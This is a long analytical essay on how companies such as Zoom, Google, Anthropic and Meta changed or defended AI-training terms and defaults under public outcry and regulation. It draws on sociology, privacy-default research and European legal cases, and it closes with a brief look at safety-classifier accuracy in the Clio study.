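Sociologists studied promises of this kind long before AI. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many policies because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. These policies bring legitimacy, and with it money and customers, whether or not they improve the work. If a policy gets in the way of the work, the organisation may keep it on paper while staff carry on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called "decoupling". Decoupling lasts only if nobody examines the work closely, so they expected such organisations to avoid inspection and choose goals that are easy to meet. Their examples included hospitals, which can more easily show that they treated patients than that they cured them.

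Lauren Edelman found something similar in employment law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination but left it unclear what employers had to do about it. Many responded by writing anti-discrimination rules and opening equal-opportunity offices. In a 1992 study of 346 organisations, Edelman argued that these let employers demonstrate compliance while keeping much of their freedom over hiring and promotion. In later work, she and her colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted such offices and rules as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. This is often called symbolic compliance. Edelman thought it could still lead to real changes, since an equal-opportunity officer may push for them, but new terms of service don't create such a position.

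The best numbers on how companies present themselves under attack come from *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013), a study of 221 boycotts of publicly traded US companies that six national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. For each boycott, McDonnell and King counted the press releases in which the company advertised its good works, such as disaster relief or support for the arts, in the six months before and the six months after. They then matched each target with a large company that had a similar reputation, had issued a similar number of these press releases, and was not being boycotted at the time.

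The boycotted companies rose from an average of 2.42 of these press releases to 3.37, while the comparison group fell slightly, from 2.61 to about 2.4. After adjusting for how many other press releases each company issued, the boycotted companies' output rose by nearly 60% relative to the comparison group. Each extra newspaper article about a boycott was associated with about 12% more such claims.

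None of the press releases that companies issued after a boycott mentioned the boycott, and the companies did not give more money per announcement than before. McDonnell and King still describe these efforts as "no less real than concessions", and think they can gradually change a company that keeps making them.

This research only partly fits Zoom, Slack, Adobe and WeTransfer. All four addressed the complaint directly, which the boycotted companies' press releases avoided doing. Adobe also partly followed the boycotted companies' approach, since its page of commitments to creators advertises its support for a bill to protect artists from AI imitations of their style.

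Decoupling also normally means that the official policy looks better than the practice. If the companies were honest, their old terms looked worse than their practice, and the rewrites closed the gap. Meyer and Rowan's point about inspection applies better, because the companies asked users to believe statements about their internal systems on the basis of new text and explanations.

### How new wording can bind a company

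A company can get into legal trouble for breaking a published promise. Suppose Zoom decided in 2027 to train a model on meetings that customers had recorded in 2025, after Zoom told them it would not do this. If it trained on them secretly, its promise would be false, and US consumer-protection law bans deceptive business practices.

Zoom could not safely solve this by quietly editing the terms first. The FTC, which enforces that law, warned against the tactic in a blog post of 13 February 2024 (date from Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law*, 2024). It said a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. It reasoned in part that users who chose a service for its privacy promises may find it hard to leave when the company drops those promises.

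The FTC cited two of its own cases. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading courses, with changing its privacy policy, without telling customers or getting their consent, so that it could share their data with third parties. In 2023 it made a similar allegation against a genetic testing company. Neither case involved AI, but the FTC said the same principle applies.

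This changes the calculation in the cheapest-reply rule, because a flat promise raises a company's expected legal costs if it trains on user data anyway. The exact wording therefore matters a great deal. Zoom's final text is the strongest of the four because it covers all AI models and nearly everything customers say or share in a meeting. Slack's promise is limited to generative models, and Adobe's to Firefly. WeTransfer's is broad but sits outside the licence clause. That placement may not matter much to the FTC, which can also pursue misleading claims a company makes outside its contracts.

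But the protection has gaps. The FTC warned only that hidden changes to how companies treat data they already hold "may be" illegal. A company that clearly announces a new policy and applies it only to new data faces much less legal risk. WeTransfer can still change its terms at its "sole discretion", and anyone who keeps using the service accepts the new version. Its US terms also require individual arbitration for most disputes and bar class actions unless the user opts out within 30 days, so few people would find it worthwhile to enforce the promise themselves. VentureBeat thought the FTC's warning came late, since Google had already changed its privacy policy in July 2023.

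A larger problem is that the FTC can act on a broken promise only if someone discovers the breach. Rewritten terms are therefore more likely to restrain a company whose staff might report a breach, or whose lawyers are cautious, than one confident that nobody will report it.

### What the companies learned

Adobe now introduces new terms with plain summaries of what has changed. Its chief privacy officer, Nubiaa Shabaka, told Bloomberg Government that the company also wants community members to read new terms before they are published, in case the wording has consequences the lawyers did not intend. Such readers might well have caught the line about "automated and manual methods".

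There is less sign that companies learned from each other. When WeTransfer drafted its new licence in 2025, it asked for perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, transferable and sub-licensable rights, the same six terms Zoom had used in 2023.

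## Companies that changed a default or kept it: Google and Anthropic

Google and Anthropic both openly said they would train on user data, so they could not answer their critics by saying that users had misread the terms. The arguments were about settings, specifically what users had to do to refuse and what they lost by refusing. Google announced a change after almost six months. Anthropic gave its users ten more days to decide and otherwise kept to its plan.

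### Google ties search history to training

Until June 2026, the Web & App Activity setting controlled whether Google saved people's searches to their accounts. Google then began moving seven services (Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News) to a new setting called Search Services History. The new setting would be on for anyone who had the old one on, according to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*. While it was on, Google could use the saved history to train generative AI models. Users could prevent this only by turning off saved history, which left them no record of later searches to look back at.

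The history includes more than typed searches. Google's *Find & manage Search Services History* lists answers from its AI search mode, the places people view in Maps, the travel they book, the news articles they read, and recordings of them practising a language in Translate. If two people share a device, one person's history can include the other's activity. Google keeps the data it trains on for up to four years, disconnected from the user's account. It does not train on the search history of people whose accounts come from a school or university.

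Google announced all this by email. *Google to stop blocking search history* (Smalley, 2026) reported that many people missed the message and that its subject line did not mention AI. Search Engine Roundtable published the text of one such email, which presented the new settings as a way to "better tailor your experience" and mentioned AI models only near the end of a paragraph about saved images and recordings.

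Lauren Weinstein, who runs a privacy mailing list, noticed early that Google would now save the images and other media people sent it. *Changes to Google Privacy Policies* (Weinstein, 2026), posted on 4 June, described most of the update as a fairly straightforward reorganisation but objected to this change. He titled the next day's post *The most dangerous change in Google's privacy policies newly announced*. Google turned on media saving for everyone who had Web & App Activity on. Users could turn it off and keep the rest of their history, which gave them at least a partial opt-out for pictures and recordings.

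It is unclear how much of the training was new. Smalley reported that Google said it would begin training on people's search history and activity in the other services. But in the email, Google said it used saved media to improve its AI models "like your Search services history", which suggests it was already training on the text, or at least thought it was allowed to. If so, part of the summer's anger was about an old practice that people had just discovered, as happened at Slack.

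The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Consumer Federation of America criticised the policy. According to TechSpot's *Google will finally let you keep your search history*, they objected more to how much people had to give up to opt out than to any lack of an opt-out. In August the law firm Migliaccio & Rathod announced that it was investigating possible claims against Google.

### What Google conceded in November

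On 30 November Google announced a separate setting that will let people keep their history while opting out of training. It gave no reason and did not acknowledge the complaints. TechSpot found no evidence that the law firm's investigation had prompted the change. The complaints probably contributed to it, but Google had announced the same separation for Gemini two weeks earlier and may simply have been making its products consistent.

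The new setting applies only to future activity. Google has not said whether it will remove a user's earlier data from its training sets when they opt out. Its July rules let it keep using any history that a user had not deleted, even after they switched history off. With a four-year limit on training data, searches that Google added to a training set in summer 2026 could still be there in 2030.

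Google Search's opt-out from AI training isn't available yet. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training* that Google will introduce it around the world over the coming months. Until it reaches them, users still have to choose between keeping their history and refusing training.

Google also has not said exactly what the setting covers. It named Search, Maps and Shopping, but Smalley could not tell whether Flights, Hotels, Translate and News were included. They probably are, because the new control belongs to Search Services History, which covers all seven, but users might reasonably want Google to confirm this.

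TechSpot wrote that Google had not said whether training would be on or off by default, but TechRadar's *Google is finally letting you keep your Search History* called the setting an opt-out. TechRadar is probably right, because Google describes the setting as a way to "opt out".

McNeal reported that under the new Gemini settings, history and training are both off by default, which would be a much bigger concession than an extra switch. But according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats*, on 8 November Google's help pages still listed activity saving, and with it training, as on by default for adults. McNeal's instructions cover people whose history is off, so he may have been describing what they would see rather than a new default for everyone.

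### Anthropic moves the other way

Training on consumer data was still opt-in at Anthropic in August 2025, when the company announced that it would ask every user of its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether to allow it. This included people who used its coding tool, Claude Code, through those plans. Business, government, education and API customers kept their existing terms.

Existing users saw a pop-up about the new terms. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now" button, and a small switch for training that Anthropic had already turned on. The text beside the switch began "You can help". Someone who clicked Accept without noticing the switch agreed to training as well as the new terms. The Decoder thought this screen was a clear example of a "dark pattern", a design that steers people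 into a choice they might not otherwise make.

Anthropic gave its reasons in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. It said the data would help future models improve at "skills like coding, analysis, and reasoning" and make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. In the privacy policy itself, Anthropic cited a broader interest in ensuring that AI has a positive effect on society. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, observed that this matched Anthropic's image as a safety and research company.

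The choice also determined how long Anthropic kept a user's chats. For people who refused, the period stayed at 30 days. For people who allowed training, Anthropic extended it to five years for any chat they started or resumed after that. Anthropic says it may keep these chats in a de-identified form. Users can delete a conversation to keep it out of future training. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning the setting off later also stops the company from using stored chats for future training, but not from finishing a training run that has already started.

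This default was worse for privacy than the one it replaced, but Anthropic did some things better than Google. It asked every active user to choose, and people who refused lost no features. The Decoder reported that anyone who didn't opt out by the deadline would be allowing training, but Anthropic said that after the deadline people had to choose before they could continue using Claude. So ignoring the pop-up did not count as agreement, although clicking Accept in a hurry did.

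The Decoder also argued that the screen broke European privacy law, under which a box ticked in advance is not valid consent. This objection applies only if Anthropic relied on consent as its legal basis, and Wheeler found that the new policy cited a "legitimate interest", a separate basis with its own tests under European law. That weakens The Decoder's prediction that regulators would soon step in, though it doesn't make the screen any fairer to someone who missed the switch.

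Anthropic originally set the deadline for 28 September, the date in an archived copy of its *Consumer Terms of Service*, and later moved it to 8 October. (Wheeler gives 25 September for the privacy policy.) The extension helped people who wanted more time to decide, but Anthropic left the training setting on by default and kept the five-year retention period. A year later, it still trained Claude on chats by default.

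### Optery's full reversal

Optery, a small company that removes people's personal details from Google and people-search sites, gave up much more. It had changed its terms to say that it might send customers' data to OpenAI, with this turned on by default. A privacy forum stopped recommending the service over the change. 404 Media's *Privacy Service Optery Faces Backlash After Plan to Send OpenAI User Data* reported that Optery then made the transfer opt-in over a weekend.

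Optery was not planning to train a model. Its chief executive told 404 Media that it had picked OpenAI partly because OpenAI's model was powerful enough to use without training on customers' data. Still, Optery changed its default completely, which Anthropic did not do and Google apparently did not do in its search services.

### Why the default matters more than the switch

Much of the evidence on how rarely people change privacy settings comes from online advertising. The US advertising industry's AdChoices program lets people opt out of ads based on their browsing. In *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (2020), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du found that people who had opted out accounted for 0.23% of the US ad impressions they studied.

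People show the same inertia with cookie notices when the default is to refuse. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested different notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They concluded that fewer than 0.1% of people would actively agree to third-party cookies if websites left the boxes unticked and asked about each purpose separately. Most people in both this study and the AdChoices one probably wanted to get on with what they were doing, since the two results would contradict each other if they reflected how people feel about tracking.

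A preset answer still has a large effect when everyone has to look at the question, as Anthropic's users did. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people filling in an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about more surveys. 
When people had to tick a box to be told about them, 48% ended up on the list, compared with 96% when they had to tick a box to stay off it.

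Consent also depends on which buttons people see. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) found that removing the "reject" button from the first page of a cookie notice raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment had only 40 participants, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Apple provided a much bigger test in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. In the first few weeks, the analytics company Flurry estimated that about 4% of US users and 12% of users worldwide allowed it. Companies that counted only people who had seen the prompt reported much higher rates, so Flurry's figures are probably a lower bound. Before 2021, iPhone owners could already limit ad tracking in a settings menu, and most had not, but many evidently objected to tracking once they were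 asked.

Chatbots may be different. People might care more about a conversation about their divorce than about a cookie, and they might also value better models more than better adverts. Opt-out rates would be the obvious evidence, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to publish them. Anthropic must have an unusually reliable figure, because everyone who kept using Claude after 8 October 2025 had to choose whether to allow training on their chats. That figure would be strong evidence of what users of the other chatbots would do if asked.

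### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users who each have 100 chats a month, or a billion chats in total. The percentages below are made up, but the research suggests their order is roughly right. The first row assumes that few people will give up their chat history to avoid training.

| How the company asks | Users' response | Chats available for training each month |
|---|---|---|
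| Training bundled with history | 4% refuse | 960 million |
| Separate opt-out in a settings menu | 10% refuse | 900 million |
| Compulsory screen with the switch preset to on | 20% refuse | 800 million |
| Compulsory screen with no preset answer | 50% refuse | 500 million |
| Opt-in in a settings menu | 10% agree | 100 million |

A company that moves from the first row to the second, as Google plans to, gives up 60 million chats a month, or about 6%. If it moved straight to opt-in, it would give up 860 million, or about 90%. Anthropic moved from the last row to the third, which in this example multiplies its monthly supply of chats by eight. Keeping chats longer increases the total further. A company that collects 800 million chats a month and keeps them for five years could eventually hold 48 billion.

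However, the first hundred million chats probably improve a model more than the next hundred million, so a company that switched to opt-in might lose 90% of the data but much less than 90% of the benefit. On the other hand, the people who opt in may differ from other users. If few programmers agreed, for instance, even a large dataset could have few of the coding tasks the developer wanted. To estimate how much it would lose by switching to opt-in, a company would need to know how quickly the benefit of additional chats declines and which users would agree. Outsiders know neither.

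### Why Google gave way and Anthropic did not

The table puts the same four questions to these three disputes.

| Company | Did the data flow change? | Did the default change? | Can outsiders check it? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (search services) | It will, for the future activity of people who opt out | Apparently not | Only that the switch exists, once it arrives | Too early to say |
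| Anthropic | No, the only known concession was a later deadline | No, it stayed on | Only the screen and the switch | The disputed default still stood in September 2026 |
| Optery | Yes, for customers who do not opt in | Yes, to opt-in | Only the setting | Unknown |

The simplest explanation is that Google had to give up less than Anthropic to satisfy its critics. Google could resolve their complaint by adding one switch, which research on defaults suggests most people will leave alone. Anthropic's critics objected to the preset answer itself. To satisfy them, Anthropic would have had to present the choice neutrally or return to opt-in, and either would probably have lost it much of the data it had changed its terms to get. This fits the rule that companies choose the reply that requires them to give up the least.

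What users lost by refusing also mattered. Someone who disliked Anthropic's plan could turn off the setting, keep every feature, and have their chats stored for no longer than before. They then had much less reason to keep complaining, like the parents in Hirschman's example who had moved their children to private schools. People who objected to Google's plan could solve their own problem only by giving up their search history, so they stayed annoyed.

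Competition probably explains less. Most of Anthropic's big rivals already had the default it was adopting, so an unhappy Claude user had few better places to go. But leaving Google isn't easy either, especially for someone who depends on years of saved searches and places, and Google still changed course.

Optery was exposed in a way that Google and Anthropic were not, because it sells privacy to people who take advice from privacy forums. It could plausibly lose a noticeable share of its new business by losing one recommendation. Google is in no such danger from a mailing list. Anthropic advertises its concern for safety, which by Baron's reasoning should have made it an easier target, but it could present the training as part of its safety work. Optery could hardly present sending people's details to another company as part of deleting them.

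These three disputes differ in too many ways to show which difference was decisive, and it isn't certain that complaints influenced Google at all. But the price explanation can be tested. It implies that large developers will add new privacy settings fairly readily but resist changing the defaults for people who never open the settings menu. If a large developer switched training on consumer chats from opt-out to opt-in after an outcry, that would be strong evidence against the explanation. Google may already have done so, if McNeal is right about Gemini's new default.

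## What regulators and courts add to public outcry

Google added its search-history switch without a court order, so complaints alone may sometimes be enough to change a product. But regulators and judges can do things users can't, such as demand internal documents or forbid a practice. In October 2026, Meta faced an outcry, a court order and a competition inquiry within about two weeks, all over new terms for businesses, and it backed down in stages.

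### Meta's crawling clause

Meta's Commercial Terms apply to any business that uses Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, even one that has a Facebook page but never buys an advert, according to Kubicki's *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* (2026). Meta planned to introduce a new version of the terms on 30 October.

In the new version, businesses would authorise Meta to crawl their websites, meaning to visit and copy the pages with automated software. The clause, reprinted in Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026), covered sites "associated with your products or services" and sites "made available through your or users' use" of Meta's products. The second phrase could arguably include any page that someone links to in a post, though a business can hardly give permission for somebody else's site. Meta could also create "test credentials",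 presumably so that its crawlers could log in to sites that require an account, and could use whatever it collected to "provide, develop, improve, research, train" its products.

Kubicki found no crawling clause in the Commercial Terms of March 2024, but Meta's advertising terms of August 2025 already let the company crawl advertisers' sites. The new terms would have extended this to everyone else.

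This was bundled consent on a large scale. Heer (2026), in *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, found no way to refuse except deleting the business's Meta accounts. A local newspaper that gets many of its readers through Facebook would have had to let Meta copy its articles without payment or give up those readers.

Anyone can already copy a public web page, so the clause mattered mainly because Meta could cite it in court. In the US, AI developers usually defend such copying as "fair use", an exception to copyright, and Heer notes that judges have disagreed about this. He thought the clause would protect Meta if that defence failed. Publishers can also use a file called robots.txt to list the pages they want crawlers to avoid, but signing a contract that permits crawling might override it.

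Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, argued that when Meta asked for permission, it implicitly admitted needing it. That doesn't quite follow, because a company might seek permission as a second defence in case its first one fails.

### How Meta backed down

Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, broke the story on 15 October. It had asked three legal experts to read the terms, and reported that Meta could argue the terms allowed it to scrape news sites and train AI on the articles. The next day, the News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group for US publishers, called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal."

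Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied on X that the update was "not about scraping news sites". He said Meta wanted accurate information about products for sale on other websites, for use in adverts and recommendations. According to Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, Meta also removed the word "train" that day and limited its use of the content to "advertising and business products". (Bot Mutiny dates the removal to 17 October. Cole (2026), in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*, puts it after Meta first postponed the terms, which is too late.)

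Removing one word from the terms did not settle much. *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (Heer, 2026) notes that legal experts told Nieman Lab the revised terms still allowed broad scraping. Meta might also still have argued that it could use news articles to improve the AI tools it sells for producing adverts, since those are presumably "advertising and business products".

The other steps followed quickly. The table lists each concession beside the pressure that came just before it, or on the same day.

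| Date | Pressure on Meta | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Nieman Lab's report, then publishers' complaints | Removed "train" and narrowed the permitted uses |
| 23 October | UK politicians and German publishers called for regulators to step in, and the UK competition regulator contacted Meta | Moved the start date from 30 October to 20 November |
| 28 October | Norwegian media companies went to court and won an injunction | Promised to consult publishers first, even if that meant a longer delay |
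| 2–5 November | The UK opened a formal inquiry and a Brazilian court issued an injunction | Postponed the terms indefinitely and took down the preview |

The Norwegian case took about two days. EconoTimes' *Norwegian Media Groups Seek Court Order Pausing Meta Terms* (2026) reported on 27 October that ten media groups, including the broadcasters NRK and TV 2, had asked the Oslo District Court to block Meta's terms until it could examine whether they were legal. The court agreed the next day. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta delays new terms after challenge from Norway media* (2026) counts 180 companies, perhaps because the large groups own many newspapers. The Norwegian Media Businesses' Association, which supported the case, said the court had accepted that Meta holds a dominant position and that the terms were unreasonable.

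On 30 October, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position by imposing unfair terms (CMA, 2026). Competition law suits a dispute like this one because objectors such as newspapers that depend on Facebook for readers can complain ("voice", in Hirschman's terms) but can't easily leave ("exit").

### Which step moved the company

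Publicity was enough to change the wording. Meta removed "train" one day after the first report, before any court or regulator had publicly acted. This was also about the easiest response available, as we would expect if companies answer backlash with whatever takes the least effort.

The first delay is harder to explain. The CMA says the delay followed "active engagement" with Meta, but the CMA has an interest in taking credit, and politicians and publishers were also complaining loudly in the same week.

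Stone promised to consult publishers on the same day as the Oslo ruling, and it isn't clear which came first. If Stone posted first, the ruling can't have caused the promise, although the lawsuit could have. The CMA's formal inquiry began two days later, so it can't have caused the promise. But Meta had been talking to the CMA for at least a week and may have seen the inquiry coming. Baron described the same problem with Congress and the veto, where a threat can change behavior before anyone carries it out.

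Another clue is that Meta suspended its terms everywhere, although the Oslo court presumably had no power over them outside Norway. Meta could have gone ahead elsewhere, as it did in 2024 when it paused AI training only in Europe. It may have expected other courts to follow Norway's, as Brazil's soon did, or decided that launching in the remaining countries wasn't worth the bad publicity.

Reporting probably led to the change in the text, and legal pressure probably did the most to stop the launch, though the dates can't prove this. The objectors were also unusually well placed, because publishers have lawyers, trade associations and their own newspapers, which people who dislike a chatbot's terms usually lack.

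The pause also leaves in force advertising terms that let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training (Southern, 2026, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*). Meta maintains that the new terms would not have changed how it uses crawlers, and if that is right, postponing them has not changed it either.

The UK inquiry could go further, because it covers Meta's existing terms as well as the postponed ones. The CMA's *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms* (2026) schedules information gathering until January 2027, after which the CMA may close the case.

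### Legitimate interest

Most of the earlier European disputes were about privacy law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018 and was largely kept by the UK after it left the EU, a company needs one of six legal bases to use personal data. One is consent. Another is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use people's data without asking them first, and it is the main reason AI developers in Europe can offer an opt-out instead of an opt-in.

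To rely on legitimate interests, a company must pass a three-part test. It must have a lawful and genuine purpose, such as building a chatbot. It must need the data for that purpose, and it fails this part if a less intrusive method would work about as well. Finally, the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses must not outweigh its own interests. This last part depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect. Someone who posted holiday photos in 2009, for example, could hardly have expected a company to train an image generator on them.

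The GDPR lets people object to the use of their data for AI training, but only "on grounds relating to" their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. A form that allows users to opt out without giving a reason therefore gives them more than the law requires.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published an opinion on AI models. The board accepted that developers could rely on legitimate interest if they passed the test for it in each case. It also suggested measures that would help them pass, such as an unconditional opt-out and a delay between telling people about the training and starting it. Many of the concessions companies have made in Europe closely resemble these measures.

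In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would add an article to the GDPR confirming that companies can develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest, unless another law requires consent or people's own interests outweigh the company's. The package would also create a limited exception for sensitive data, such as health information, that remains in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. The European Parliament and the member states must both approve the package, and they were still negotiating in early 2026.

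Privacy campaigners opposed the proposal, but it would change the rules on legitimate interest less than it might seem, because regulators had already accepted the basic argument. It would also strengthen the right to object by making it unconditional. It would mainly hurt people who hoped a court would one day require opt-in.

### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted before most Europeans had heard of these arguments. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats and exposed some subscribers' payment details. At the end of that month the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

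It could act alone because OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time. When a company has one, the regulator in the country of its EU headquarters normally takes the lead. Meta, X and LinkedIn all have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so complaints against them from across the EU end up with the Irish Data Protection Commission.

The order came without great public demand. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called it disproportionate, and many Italians got around it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days after the order and then recovered. They also found that use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose.

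ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after about four weeks. In exchange, OpenAI had published a clearer notice, given Europeans a form to object to training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It also let people request the deletion of false information about themselves. The Garante had wanted a way to correct such information, but OpenAI said this was technically impossible. A regulator can fairly easily order a company to stop doing something, but it can't order the company to make a model reliable if nobody knows how.

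Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI also gave users worldwide a setting that turned off both chat history and training on their chats. The timing suggests that Italy's order sped up the release, though scrutiny from other regulators and OpenAI's wish to sell to businesses may also have contributed.

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, but the concessions OpenAI had made in four weeks largely survived. ChatGPT users can still opt out in 2026, though training remains the default.

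### Meta pauses for eleven months

In May 2024 Meta told Europeans that it would start training AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts on 26 June. It relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis and offered an objection form that asked people to explain how the training would affect them. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. On 14 June, Meta paused the plan in the EU after a request from the Irish regulator on behalf of its counterparts. It also paused the plan in the UK after a similar request from the data protection regulator there.

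After a short pause in Britain, Meta announced in September 2024 that it would go ahead there with a simpler objection form. In the EU, it waited for the European Data Protection Board's opinion and began training on 27 May 2025, eleven months later than planned.

The Irish regulator listed the changes it had obtained from Meta in the meantime, including clearer notices, a longer warning period, an easier form and measures to remove identifying details. Meta also had to report to the regulator on how well these measures worked, a check that a boycott could not have imposed.

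A German consumer organisation tried to stop the restart, but the Higher Regional Court in Cologne rejected its request four days before the training began. The court's preliminary view was that Meta had a legitimate purpose and no equally effective, less intrusive way to achieve it. The judges gave weight to people's ability to object or make their posts private.

Both options depend on people knowing about the training and making the effort to act. In a 2025 survey of German Meta users, only 7% wanted Meta to train AI on their data. Noyb commissioned the survey while it was in a dispute with Meta, but only a very badly worded question could have reduced a majority to 7%.

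The right to object still existed in late October 2026, when 404 Media explained how readers in the EU and the UK could use it "for now". In most other countries, Meta trains on adults' public posts without offering an equivalent right.

### X and LinkedIn

X went further than Meta before a regulator stopped it. In late July 2024 users noticed that X had switched on a setting that let it train its chatbot, Grok, on their posts. X had been using Europeans' public posts since 7 May. In August the Irish regulator took X to the High Court in Dublin under urgent powers it had never used before. Within days X agreed to stop using the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made that promise permanent.

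The promise covered 12 weeks of posts. It did not stop X from training on later ones, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the earlier posts had already influenced a version of Grok. In April 2025 the Irish regulator opened an inquiry into whether X was training Grok lawfully on Europeans' posts. It had not announced a decision by February 2026, when it opened another inquiry into X over users' use of Grok to make sexualised images of real people.

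LinkedIn's case is smaller but allows a better comparison. In September 2024 users discovered that LinkedIn was training AI on their data by default. The company had excluded EU users from the start, but not UK users. Within days of the UK's data protection regulator raising concerns, LinkedIn suspended training on UK users' data. American users were at least as annoyed, but LinkedIn kept training on their data and offered them an opt-out.

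LinkedIn's suspension of AI training on UK users' data lasted a little over 13 months. On 3 November 2025, it began training on users' data by default in the UK and the EU, with an opt-out. The Dutch privacy regulator urged people to object before that date because removing their data from a trained model would be very difficult.

The table compares what people gained in each of these disputes with how long the interruption lasted.

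| Case | What people gained | Length of the interruption | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in Italy | A clearer notice, an objection form, deletion of false information, an age check | 4 weeks | Trains by default, with an opt-out |
| Meta in the EU | Clearer notices and an easier objection form | 11 months | Trains by default, with a right to object |
| X in the EU | A ban on using 12 weeks of posts | Permanent, for those posts only | Under investigation since April 2025 |
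| LinkedIn in the UK | A delay, with an opt-out afterwards | 13 months | Trains by default, with an opt-out |
| Meta's business terms | A promise to consult and an indefinite delay | Had not ended by 10 November 2026 | Older terms still apply |

### Does outcry work only with legal backing?

Public outcry can change company policy without legal action. Zoom and WeTransfer gave up broad legal rights within days without a court order, and Optery moved to opt-in. Regulators can also act without an outcry, as the Garante did against ChatGPT while many Italians wanted to keep using it.

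Public anger alone has mostly led large companies to reword their policies, allow extra time or add another user setting. When a large company stopped training on data it wanted, as OpenAI, Meta, X and LinkedIn all did in Europe, a regulator was involved.

The best evidence comes from LinkedIn, which suspended AI training on user data in the UK but continued it in the US during the same week. The obvious difference is that British users had a regulator with a general privacy law to enforce. However, the UK is also a much smaller market, so LinkedIn had less to lose by stopping there, and one company's decision can't rule out that explanation.

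Regulators still depend on others to point out problems. Users spotted X's setting, noyb drafted the complaints against Meta, and Nieman Lab found the crawling clause two weeks before it was due to take effect. Public attention and legal risk therefore aren't really separate in the formula for when a company gives way, because publicity raises the expected legal cost and a lawsuit generates more publicity.

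### Do legal pauses mostly postpone?

So far, companies that stopped training on user data have mostly resumed. OpenAI, Meta and LinkedIn all ended up training by default in the places where they had stopped. In Brazil, the data protection authority suspended Meta's training in July 2024 and threatened daily fines. It lifted the ban about two months later, when Meta agreed to give people better notice and an easier way to object.

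A pause may not reduce the amount of data a company eventually gets. Suppose a social network has a billion public posts and gains 100 million a year. A regulator delays training for a year, and then 4% of users object, removing 4% of the posts. The company can now train on about 1.06 billion posts, more than it had before the delay. Meta's restart worked roughly like this, because it could use old public posts as well as new ones.

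The delay still hurts the company because it can't use the data to train models in the meantime, and a year is a long time in this industry. People who object before the restart also keep their posts out of the training set altogether.

X's promise was different because it permanently excluded particular posts instead of setting a date for using them, but it covered only 12 weeks of posts. To turn a pause into a lasting ban, a court would probably have to rule that training on people's posts fails the legitimate-interest test, and the Cologne judges leaned toward the opposite view. Such a ruling will be harder to win if the Commission's proposal becomes law.

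## Whether training on user chats makes models safer

Most of the companies in these disputes ended up training on user data by default, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say this makes their models safer. When Anthropic made this argument to its users in 2025, it gave no measurements to support it.

### What real chats reveal about classifiers

When a developer invents examples to train a safety classifier, it can include only what its staff or models think of, and real users do things that nobody thought of. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic checked its classifiers against a random sample of Claude conversations. Anthropic had Claude score each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, grouped the conversations by topic, and compared the scores with how often the classifiers flagged each group.

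The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs are full of personal details, which also appear in attempts to track someone. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and ordinary programming questions about security. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they caught only 31% of the chats in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

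I doubt anyone would have thought to test a classifier on Dungeons & Dragons in advance.

 
Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's scores as correct, though, so some of these apparent mistakes may be Claude's.

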